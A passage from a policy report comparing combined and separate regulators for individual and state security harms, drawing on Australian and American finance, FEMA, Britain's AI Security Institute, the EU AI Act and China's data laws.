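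In July 2010 Congress moved most of these powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened a year later. By the end of 2024 the bureau counted about $21 billion in compensation, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers. This is the best evidence that a separate authority can revive a neglected goal, but the bureau's later history shows that such an authority can be easy to attack. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, which led to a long court battle. It would be hard for a president to do the same to a bank regulator without putting the banks at risk.

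The British and American cases show that a single authority can neglect either goal. The FSA neglected safety in favour of conduct, and the American bank regulators did the reverse, partly because each inherited a view of its main job. An AI authority that grew out of an intelligence agency would probably favour security, and one that grew out of a data protection office would probably favour individuals. Splitting oversight should be easier for AI than for finance in one respect, because two financial regulators often supervise the same bank, whereas most employers that use screening software will never train a frontier model.

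### When separate regulators fail

Australia adopted Taylor's design in 1998, fifteen years before Britain. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates conduct. In March 2001 the insurer HIH collapsed with losses of up to A$5.3 billion, the largest corporate failure in the country's history at the time. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2003 that HIH's mismanagement had caused the collapse, but that APRA had missed warnings and responded too slowly. The reorganisation had weakened supervision because many experienced insurance supervisors left instead of moving to APRA.

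Conduct regulation did no better. A second royal commission, under the former judge Kenneth Hayne, found that banks had charged customers for advice they never received, and had charged customers who had died. In its final report of February 2019, Hayne criticised ASIC for negotiating with banks that it should have taken to court. ASIC had no duty to keep banks solvent, so that duty cannot explain its reluctance to sue. Hayne still wanted to keep the two regulators separate, but recommended a legal duty for them to cooperate and share information, and a new body to assess how well both did their work.

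The regulatory structure alone evidently does not decide whether banks fail. Admirers of Taylor's model often mention that Australia's banks came through 2008 without a collapse, but the Australian government had guaranteed bank deposits and borrowing. The Netherlands, which had adopted a similar split in 2002, had to nationalise the Dutch business of Fortis and put €10 billion into ING.

Theory also gives a reason to keep conflicting jobs in one agency. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine the reforms that followed the US housing collapse and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. An agency with several missions performs poorly when staff do not know which comes first, but separate agencies can do even worse if the tasks need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most where that confusion does the greatest damage. The argument for splitting AI oversight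 is therefore strongest where the harms involve different companies, evidence and staff.

### Disaster relief inside a security department

The US Department of Homeland Security combined a security mission with everyday protection on a much larger scale. President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 by merging several disaster agencies. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) describes FEMA as a small agency whose interest in terrorism was limited to domestic political radicals. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the department in November 2002, and FEMA joined it in March 2003 along with the Coast Guard, the immigration agencies and many others.

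*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) explains the merger partly by politics. President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had suggested. The paper argues that the size served domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. Agencies that received new security duties without enough extra money had to take resources from their older work, some of which the administration was glad to see shrink. It adds that earlier presidents had also used reorganisation to gain control over unrelated functions, as Carter did when creating the Energy Department. This mechanism differs from the multitask model because the people in charge want the neglect.

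In *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, Cuéllar recounts how members of Congress from both parties tried and failed to keep the Coast Guard out of the Department of Homeland Security. They foresaw a danger to its enforcement of environmental and safety rules at sea. The 2002 act ordered the department to keep the Coast Guard's older functions intact, but Cuéllar found that new missions and shifting budgets were still putting pressure on the Coast Guard's regulatory work.

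The effect on disaster relief was clear in the department's grants to police, firefighters and other emergency workers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the money went to programmes focused on terrorism. On 29 August Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast and flooded New Orleans. It killed more than 1,000 people, and tens of thousands waited for days in the city without adequate food, water or transport.

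The merger was only one cause of the failure. FEMA's director had little experience of disasters, and the city and state governments made serious mistakes of their own. FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. A law passed in October 2006 kept FEMA in the department but protected its functions and resources from transfer, and its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 earned much better reviews. A combined authority can apparently look after its weaker goal if the law stops its leaders from diverting that goal's budget.

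FEMA's record is relevant to AI mainly for its politics. It illustrates how fear of a hostile attack can draw money away from a danger that is more familiar and, in this case, more likely. It does not set individual harms against state security harms, since hurricanes and terrorist attacks can both be catastrophic.

The department existed because separate authorities had failed. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in July 2004 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, held a US visa. The CIA also knew that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put the two men on the watchlist for border officials until late August 2001. When the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began looking for Mihdhar, officials told a criminal investigator in New York not to join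 the search, because they thought the rules kept intelligence material out of criminal cases. Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

A similar gap could open in AI oversight. An equality regulator that found strange results in a hiring tool might treat them as ordinary bias, when a security agency would have recognised that a foreign rival had corrupted the tool's training data. The Commission proposed a joint counterterrorism centre and wider sharing of information rather than a merger of the agencies, and it advised against taking domestic intelligence away from the FBI. It also called on Congress to simplify its own supervision of the Department of Homeland Security. *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*, by Welder and Kwon, reports that this call went unheeded for at least two decades, which shows that a combined department can still have several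 overseers.

### The change at Britain's AI institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest example in AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute tested models and published research but was not a regulator. Societal impacts were one of its four areas of work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. By early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and planned to grow to 50 or 60 by the end of the year. Its third progress report announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts.

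The government dropped bias from the institute's remit when it changed the name in February 2025. Kyle justified the change in the letter to Parliament by saying that AI systems had become markedly better at tasks relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, that the public expected such a body to concentrate on security, and that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without controlling its dangers. The UK government also promised that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever". Neither document contains evidence that research on bias had held back the security work.

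Kyle insisted that the change would not affect the institute's work, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with calls that week to be less risk-averse about AI, which suggests that both politics and evidence about AI capabilities influenced the change.

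In the multitask model, officials gradually abandon whatever nobody measures, but here a minister made the choice openly. Biber observes that when a legislature wants an agency to favour one goal, the agency is only following instructions, and the same is true here. Still, the weaker goal had little protection, because no statute defined the institute's remit and the government could drop bias from the institute's remit with a press release.

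The department's replacement work was modest. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition the government had opened in October 2023, offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias, while the institute's predecessor had started with £100 million. Kyle's other answer was AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that assurance received more support, including an £11 million innovation fund. But assurance covers every kind of fault, not only discrimination. Rejected job applicants could still bring claims under the Equality Act 2010, but they had lost a well-funded public body that might have studied the tools.

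The replacement arrangement did not last long either. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government broke up Kyle's old department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where the department's main functions went. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, while online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. The same changes moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. The list has no entry for algorithmic bias or AI assurance, so it is unclear which minister is now responsible for the work the institute gave up.

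Meanwhile the institute has grown into a security body of more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute is testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and helping to plan the government's response if AI agents cause serious harm. The statement began with harms to individuals, such as deepfake fraud and blackmail with fake nude images, but the specific measures in the rest of it mostly concerned government cyber defences, essential services and the testing of advanced models. Two pilot programmes had already used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

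Narrowing the institute's remit has not solved its other problems. It still has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how it lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked American developers to let US agencies go first. They would like it to support Britain's assurance industry, but that would take a deliberate political decision to widen its remit again, and they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. Its work on its chosen subject is also far from finished. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

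Removing bias from the AI Security Institute's remit may also have allowed a different conflict, between promoting AI and judging its safety. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI for defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible both for the AI Security Institute and for spreading AI through the civil service. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress decided that the body promoting a technology should not also judge its safety.

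## The EU AI Act: both harms in one law

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the leading example of a law that covers both individual and state security harms. It regulates software that ranks job applicants, software that keeps an electricity network running safely, and general-purpose models that an attacker could use against that network. Its legislators did not set out to write a security law, and the EU's treaties barred them from writing one for national security. They added most of the rules relevant to attacks during the negotiations, when they had to decide what to do about models like the one behind ChatGPT.

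### From product safety to general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on the law for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, legislators set broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies turn them into technical standards. A product that meets the standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements. For some riskier products, an independent "notified body" must also check the design. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, and national market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale.

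The Commission applied this method to "high-risk AI systems". The label covered AI that serves as a safety part of an already regulated product, such as a machine, and AI used in eight listed areas, including hiring, credit, policing and electricity supply. The proposal also banned four practices, among them social scoring by public authorities. The method depended on a system's intended purpose, so it was unclear how to classify a model that could write poems, sort CVs and look for security flaws.

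According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The Council's version would have extended some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, while Parliament preferred separate duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the deal of 9 December 2023, basic duties would apply to every general-purpose model, and extra duties concerning systemic risk would apply to the most capable ones. A code of practice, written with the industry's help, would supply the details.

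### The tiers and their enforcers

According to the preamble to the Council of the EU's text of the Act, the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, now lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet.

A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the developer checks its own compliance. An employer that uses the system must follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is being used. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system,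 but an ordinary private employer need not.

Developers of general-purpose AI must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers to evaluate the models, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

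| Tier | Example | Main enforcer | Applies from | Largest fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring | National authorities | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk: listed uses | Ranking job applicants; safety software for an electricity network | National authorities | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk: regulated products | Software in a surgical robot | National authorities | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
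| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | The model behind a chatbot | The Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

Legislators separated AI systems with a set purpose from models without one, so these tiers do not match the two kinds of harm. Individual harms and state security harms can arise in either category. The hiring tool is in the same tier as the software that protects the grid from accidents, while an attacker's general-purpose model is in a different tier.

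Whether a model is classed as having systemic risk depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, shows that a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold for a frontier model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. The Commission could therefore designate a modest model that thousands of employers rely on.

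IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act covers only models on the EU market, not research done before release. A finished model that a developer keeps for itself can still be covered. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for purely internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights, but models with systemic risk do not qualify.

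### What a rejected applicant can demand

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave people harmed by AI no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Parliament and the Council added both during the negotiations. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for a clear explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to reach a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority.

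Neither right gives the applicant any money, and the AI Office's fines go to the EU budget. To win compensation, a rejected applicant must still sue under national equality law or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In Shavell's terms, the Act raises the chance that a victim will sue under those laws.

Writers disagree about how much the AI Act's right to an explanation adds. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation. An article published by AlgoSoc predicts a limited effect, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar one. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone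 company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. But the GDPR right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so the AI Act's should help more where a recruiter makes the final choice from a ranking produced by software.

The right to an explanation does not cover safety software for water, gas, electricity and road traffic. Such software seldom makes decisions about individuals, and the exception keeps how it works out of public explanations. The Act therefore sets different disclosure rules for the two harms, which removes part of the conflict between openness and secrecy.

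People harmed by a general-purpose model itself have fewer formal options. A company that builds a product on the model can lodge a formal complaint about the developer with the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Office alerts. The Act gives no such formal role to an applicant whom the product rejected.

### The exclusion of national security

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private contractor does the work. The 2021 proposal had excluded only military systems, and the Council added national security.

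The Act excludes national security because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The preamble adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. It also addresses mixed cases. A company that sells one system to both an army and a police force must comply with the Act. A defence system becomes subject to the Act if it later goes into civilian use. The Act does not apply when an intelligence agency uses a commercial product for national security work, and critics say this gap leaves people unprotected.

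The exclusion concerns states' own use of AI. The EU can still regulate a commercial model that might help somebody attack a state, for example by blacking out a country, because the model is a product on its market. EU legislators called this danger a threat to "public security", which EU law distinguishes from national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice linked national security to the essential functions of the state and ranked it above public security.

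The AI Office must judge whether a model could help a hostile government, but national agencies hold most of the intelligence about those governments' intentions, and the Act cannot interfere with the agencies' powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has a formal partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The Act covers individual harms and the state security harms that arise from the market, and leaves other state security harms to member states.

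### What counts as systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread through the products that companies build on the models.

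*Recital 110* in the Act's preamble gives examples of both kinds of harm. It mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery of security flaws, and interference with critical infrastructure. It also mentions bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", and damage to privacy.

The word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk makes it unclear whether discrimination counts. A simple program can discriminate, as iTutorGroup's age rule did, so unfair hiring is arguably not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack fits the definition more easily, because that ability grows as models improve.

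The definition's references to reach and spread provide a good reply. Suppose a widely used model marks down CVs that mention a career break. Every hiring tool built on it may then do the same, and an applicant rejected by one employer will meet the same bias at the next. Before such models existed, a biased employer harmed only its own applicants. The legislators left both readings open, and the drafters of the code of practice had to choose between them.

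### Where rights belong in the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and they consulted about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners, starting in September 2024. Their first draft, in November, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and automated AI research. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that developers could consider.

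Civil rights campaigners protested, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that a code could not narrow a law the legislature had passed. Developers had objected from the start that the drafts were too broad.

The experts published the final code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk must always assess four dangers:

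- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists fundamental rights as one area to consider. A developer can examine discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it must assess weapons risks in full. Apart from manipulation, the compulsory list closely resembles the one in California's frontier statute, which was not meant to protect job applicants. Within the systemic-risk tier, the combined law therefore has roughly the same priorities as a separate security law.

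That result is the Act's clearest support for the premise that one goal crowds out another. How strongly it supports the premise depends on whether other laws protect job applicants well enough. The code's defenders can reasonably argue that the high-risk tier, the GDPR and equality law are better ways to address discrimination than tests of advanced models. But when the experts finished the code, the high-risk rules on hiring were still a year from taking effect.

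About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals mainly with catastrophic risk. It did not sign the copyright chapter, which protects identifiable authors and artists with claims of their own, and criticised those rules in particular as overreach.

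The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still meet their duties under the Act. Meta must do so by other means, as must xAI on transparency and copyright. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show compliance, but no legal presumption that they comply. In 2026 the legislators confirmed the code's "limited legal effect" when they removed the Commission's power to approve it formally by an implementing act.

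### How the definition of a serious incident affects reporting

Both the high-risk tier and the systemic-risk tier require developers to report "serious incidents". The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- someone's death or serious harm to health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
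- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool therefore counts as a serious incident, just as the loss of a power station does. The developer of a high-risk system has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and usually fifteen days to report any other serious incident. The two-day limit can also apply to a breach of people's rights that affects several countries. The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for models and adds one of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model.

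The Act treats both harms equally on paper, but developers may still report discrimination less often than blackouts. A blackout is obvious, while a developer may never learn that its software ranks older applicants lower. Even if it does, it must decide whether the ranking broke the law, and courts can take years over that question, as the Workday litigation shows. *AI Act Incident Notification* also criticises the Act for not making clear when an incident becomes serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an "early warning system", but for discrimination the warning depends on a developer's willingness to look for its own breaches.

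The definition has gaps on the security side as well. A failed attack that a model helped to plan would not count, because it caused none of the listed harms. A blackout that engineers reversed within a day might not count as irreversible, although any deaths it caused would still fall under the definition. A spy who used a model to steal a defence ministry's files might cause none of the four outcomes. Ortega's proposal would catch many such near misses, because it would have developers report anything that weakened their safety arguments.

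An exception in the AI Act's reporting rules separates the harms again for developers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, a copy of the rules, the Act requires these developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights for listed uses. They would report a blackout to one authority under the older law, and discrimination to another under the Act.

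The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on these rules but produced only a draft that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that the draft covered high-risk systems but not the parallel duty for models with systemic risk.

### Product safety and rights

Legal scholars criticised the Act's basic design while it was still a draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that private standards bodies would end up making decisions about people's rights with little relevant expertise or public scrutiny. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit later described the finished Act as caught between "the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights".

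Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. A technical standard can specify how to measure that gap, just as a toy standard specifies how to measure lead in paint. But it cannot set a lawful limit, because under EU equality law an employer may be able to justify the gap by the needs of the job, and a court decides that from the facts of each case. So a developer could follow every standard and still sell a tool that some employers would use unlawfully.

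Defenders of the Act reply that its tiers already separate problems that need different treatment. The systemic-risk tier has its own enforcer, code and timetable, and the Act leaves the GDPR and equality law in place for individual claims. This rebuts the charge that one set of rules governs everything, but not the scholars' main complaint that, within the high-risk tier, legislators used a single method for faulty machines and unequal treatment.

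That complaint is also only loosely related to the choice between combined and separate regimes. If the EU had passed a separate statute on hiring and credit, modelled on product safety, the standards bodies would have faced the same questions about lawful discrimination. The criticism supports the premise that the harms need different tools, but not the conclusion that those tools belong in different laws.

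### The 2026 postponement

The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Published accounts give different adoption dates because adoption took several steps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to start.

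Those rules, which cover hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to fine their developers.

The delay will last beyond the new dates for some applicants. A hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its developer later makes a significant change to its design. The exemption also covers copies of the same version that the developer sells later. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but private employers have no final date. The right to an explanation was not itself postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which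 was. A rejected applicant therefore probably cannot use it before December 2027.

The postponement delayed security protections as well as rights protections, including the duties for software that protects electricity and water networks. The new law also gave individuals some protection that they had lacked. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It lets developers and users of many more systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but does not require them to. Developers must still register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, because legislators rejected the Commission's plan to drop that requirement and only shortened the form.

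According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the delay is meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

### Why the high-risk rules were late

According to the regulation's preamble, the dates were postponed because standards were late and national authorities were set up late, and keeping the old dates would have raised costs sharply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the AI standards by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in naming their market surveillance authorities.

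Even with the standards unfinished, the Commission had alternatives to postponement. Under the Act, developers may comply without standards, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail. Companies had campaigned for a postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, and the Commission replied that there would be none. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's report on competitiveness, also recommended pausing the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed a postponement in November.

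Missing standards best explain why the EU delayed one tier of rules and not the other. Experts finished the code for general-purpose models in about ten months, while the standards bodies had failed to finish their standards in two years. Lobbying alone does not explain the difference, because companies also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models and did not get it, even though the firms that make these models are among the richest in the world. Lobbying does help to explain why the EU responded to the missing standards with a long delay.

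Combining the two harms in one law seems to have contributed little to the delay. If it had been the main cause, a dispute in one tier should have held up the other, but the rules for models started on time. The package did tie the hiring rules to an unrelated dispute. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about products that already had their own safety laws. They eventually moved machinery out of the Act's direct duties and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into the machinery law. While they argued, employers and developers did not know whether the hiring rules would start in August. The dispute was about factory equipment and did not involve national security.

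The EU also proposed a separate law to help individuals, the AI Liability Directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hiring rules in the combined Act are delayed, but they are still law. One failed directive proves little, and it might have failed in any form, but it gives no reason to think that job applicants would have fared better under a separate law.

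### The AI Office's wider remit

The 2026 regulation also brought oversight of the two harms closer together in one authority, the AI Office. Until then, the Office dealt mainly with general-purpose models, and national authorities supervised the systems that companies built on them. Now the Office alone supervises a system if the company that built it, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If Google sold a CV-sorting tool based on its Gemini model, the Office would check both the tool and the model, but a national authority would check a similar tool that a small French firm built on Gemini.

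National authorities keep some work under several exceptions, including one for safety software in critical infrastructure, so most of the Office's new work concerns individual harms. For example, the new rules ban fake intimate images. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms after users of X made sexualised pictures of real people with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Under the new rules, the Office would handle a similar case, and it also judges whether Grok's underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

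The Act will test the multitask problem directly. The AI Office can now receive complaints from members of the public about the systems it supervises, and it must answer within four months when a national authority asks it to act. It receives no comparable reminders about cyberattacks that have not happened. The legislators required the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure, but did not reserve a share for either individual harms or security harms.

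The Act still gives a role to outside monitors of the kind Biber recommends. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act. Since July 2026, these bodies have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The change may spare companies duplicate requests, but it makes the monitors depend on the body whose neglect they might want to expose. They keep any powers other laws give them to approach companies directly.

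The Office gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026 but cannot enforce the hiring rules until December 2027. For the sixteen months in between, it can act against the developers of the most capable models, while the rules for high-risk systems, including hiring tools and grid software, remain on hold.

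## China's split between personal information and important data

China first covered both harms in one law, as the EU did, but later added a separate law for each. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, dealt with both the misuse of people's data and threats to the country's networks. In 2021 the legislature added the Data Security Law, which mainly protects the state and the economy, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which mainly protects individuals. China also has rules specifically for AI, but these three laws affect AI too, because developers train models on data and employers use data to rank applicants.

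### From one law to three

The law professor Jia (2024) recounts in *Authoritarian Privacy* that in 2003 a government office asked scholars to draft a general law on personal information. The draft stalled, and lawmakers added protections piece by piece to criminal, tort and consumer law. The Cybersecurity Law then went further, requiring companies that ran networks to get consent before collecting personal data, to collect only data related to their services, and to correct or delete personal data in some circumstances. It also required operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending either abroad. Livingston (2023) points out in *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms* that the law did not define important data.

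This history counts against simply preferring separate laws. China took eighteen years to pass a standalone law on personal information, and in the meantime a security law gave people some rights over their data. The standalone law, which took effect in November 2021, gave them considerably more protection, including special rules for sensitive information and much larger fines for companies.

The Data Security Law had taken effect two months earlier. It requires regulators to grade data by the harm its misuse could do, and to compile catalogues of important data for stricter protection. The two laws are less separate than their titles suggest, however. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, fills in the details of both, with one chapter on personal information and another on important data.

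The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) drew the line between personal information and important data most clearly in national standard GB/T 43697-2024. *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (SAMR, 2024) defines important data as data from a particular field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked, altered or destroyed. A note adds that data affecting only "the organization itself or individual citizens" generally does not count as important data.

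The note separates the two harms almost exactly as a supporter of separate regimes would, but the definition covers much more than state security harm. For example, unpublished figures on commodity trading might affect the economy without weakening the state's ability to protect its territory or essential services.

In June 2026, six Chinese agencies published a guide for financial information companies that explicitly ranks the harms. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun explain in *从原则到细则* (段, 权 and colleagues, 2026) that data becomes "important" if its misuse would do even ordinary harm to national security. If the misuse would harm only individuals or organisations, the data can be graded no higher than "sensitive general data", a lower grade, however severe the harm. This ranking determines only how closely the state supervises the data and does not reduce people's rights under the Personal Information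 Protection Law.

### How the two tracks work

A company can tell from the law itself whether it holds personal information, which is defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the company needs the person's consent to process it, or one of six other grounds, such as a contract with that person or a public health emergency. Sensitive information, which includes health records, facial data, bank accounts and location tracking, requires separate consent. People can see and copy their information, correct mistakes and, in some cases, have it deleted.

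The law also covers the hiring case. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that a machine made alone. These rights apply even if no regulator has listed hiring as a high-risk use. Someone who suffers a loss can sue, and the company must pay unless it proves it was not at fault. The EU's failed AI Liability Directive would have similarly eased claimants' burden of proof. Public prosecutors can also sue on behalf of many people at once.

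A company cannot identify important data from its definition alone, as it can with personal information. Regulators for each industry and region draw up catalogues, companies check their holdings and declare what seems to qualify, and officials confirm the classification by notifying the company or publishing it. The company must then put a senior manager in charge of data security, assess the risks before sharing the data, and send officials a risk report every year. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) describes the detailed measures, in force since 20 August 2026. Companies have 20 working days to file each report, and the assessment should cover new risks from AI, such as a model memorising and revealing its training data.

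| | Personal information | Important data |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies it | The company, using the definition in the law | The company proposes and officials confirm |
| Main duties | Consent or another legal ground; notice; collecting no more than necessary | A senior manager for data security; yearly risk reports to officials |
| Role of individuals | They can see, correct and sometimes delete their data, and sue | None in the classification; they can claim only for damage, under general law |
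| Before export | Separate consent, and usually a standard contract or certification; state assessment for large volumes | State assessment |
| Largest company fine | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 2 million yuan for breaches of handling duties; 10 million yuan for unlawful export |

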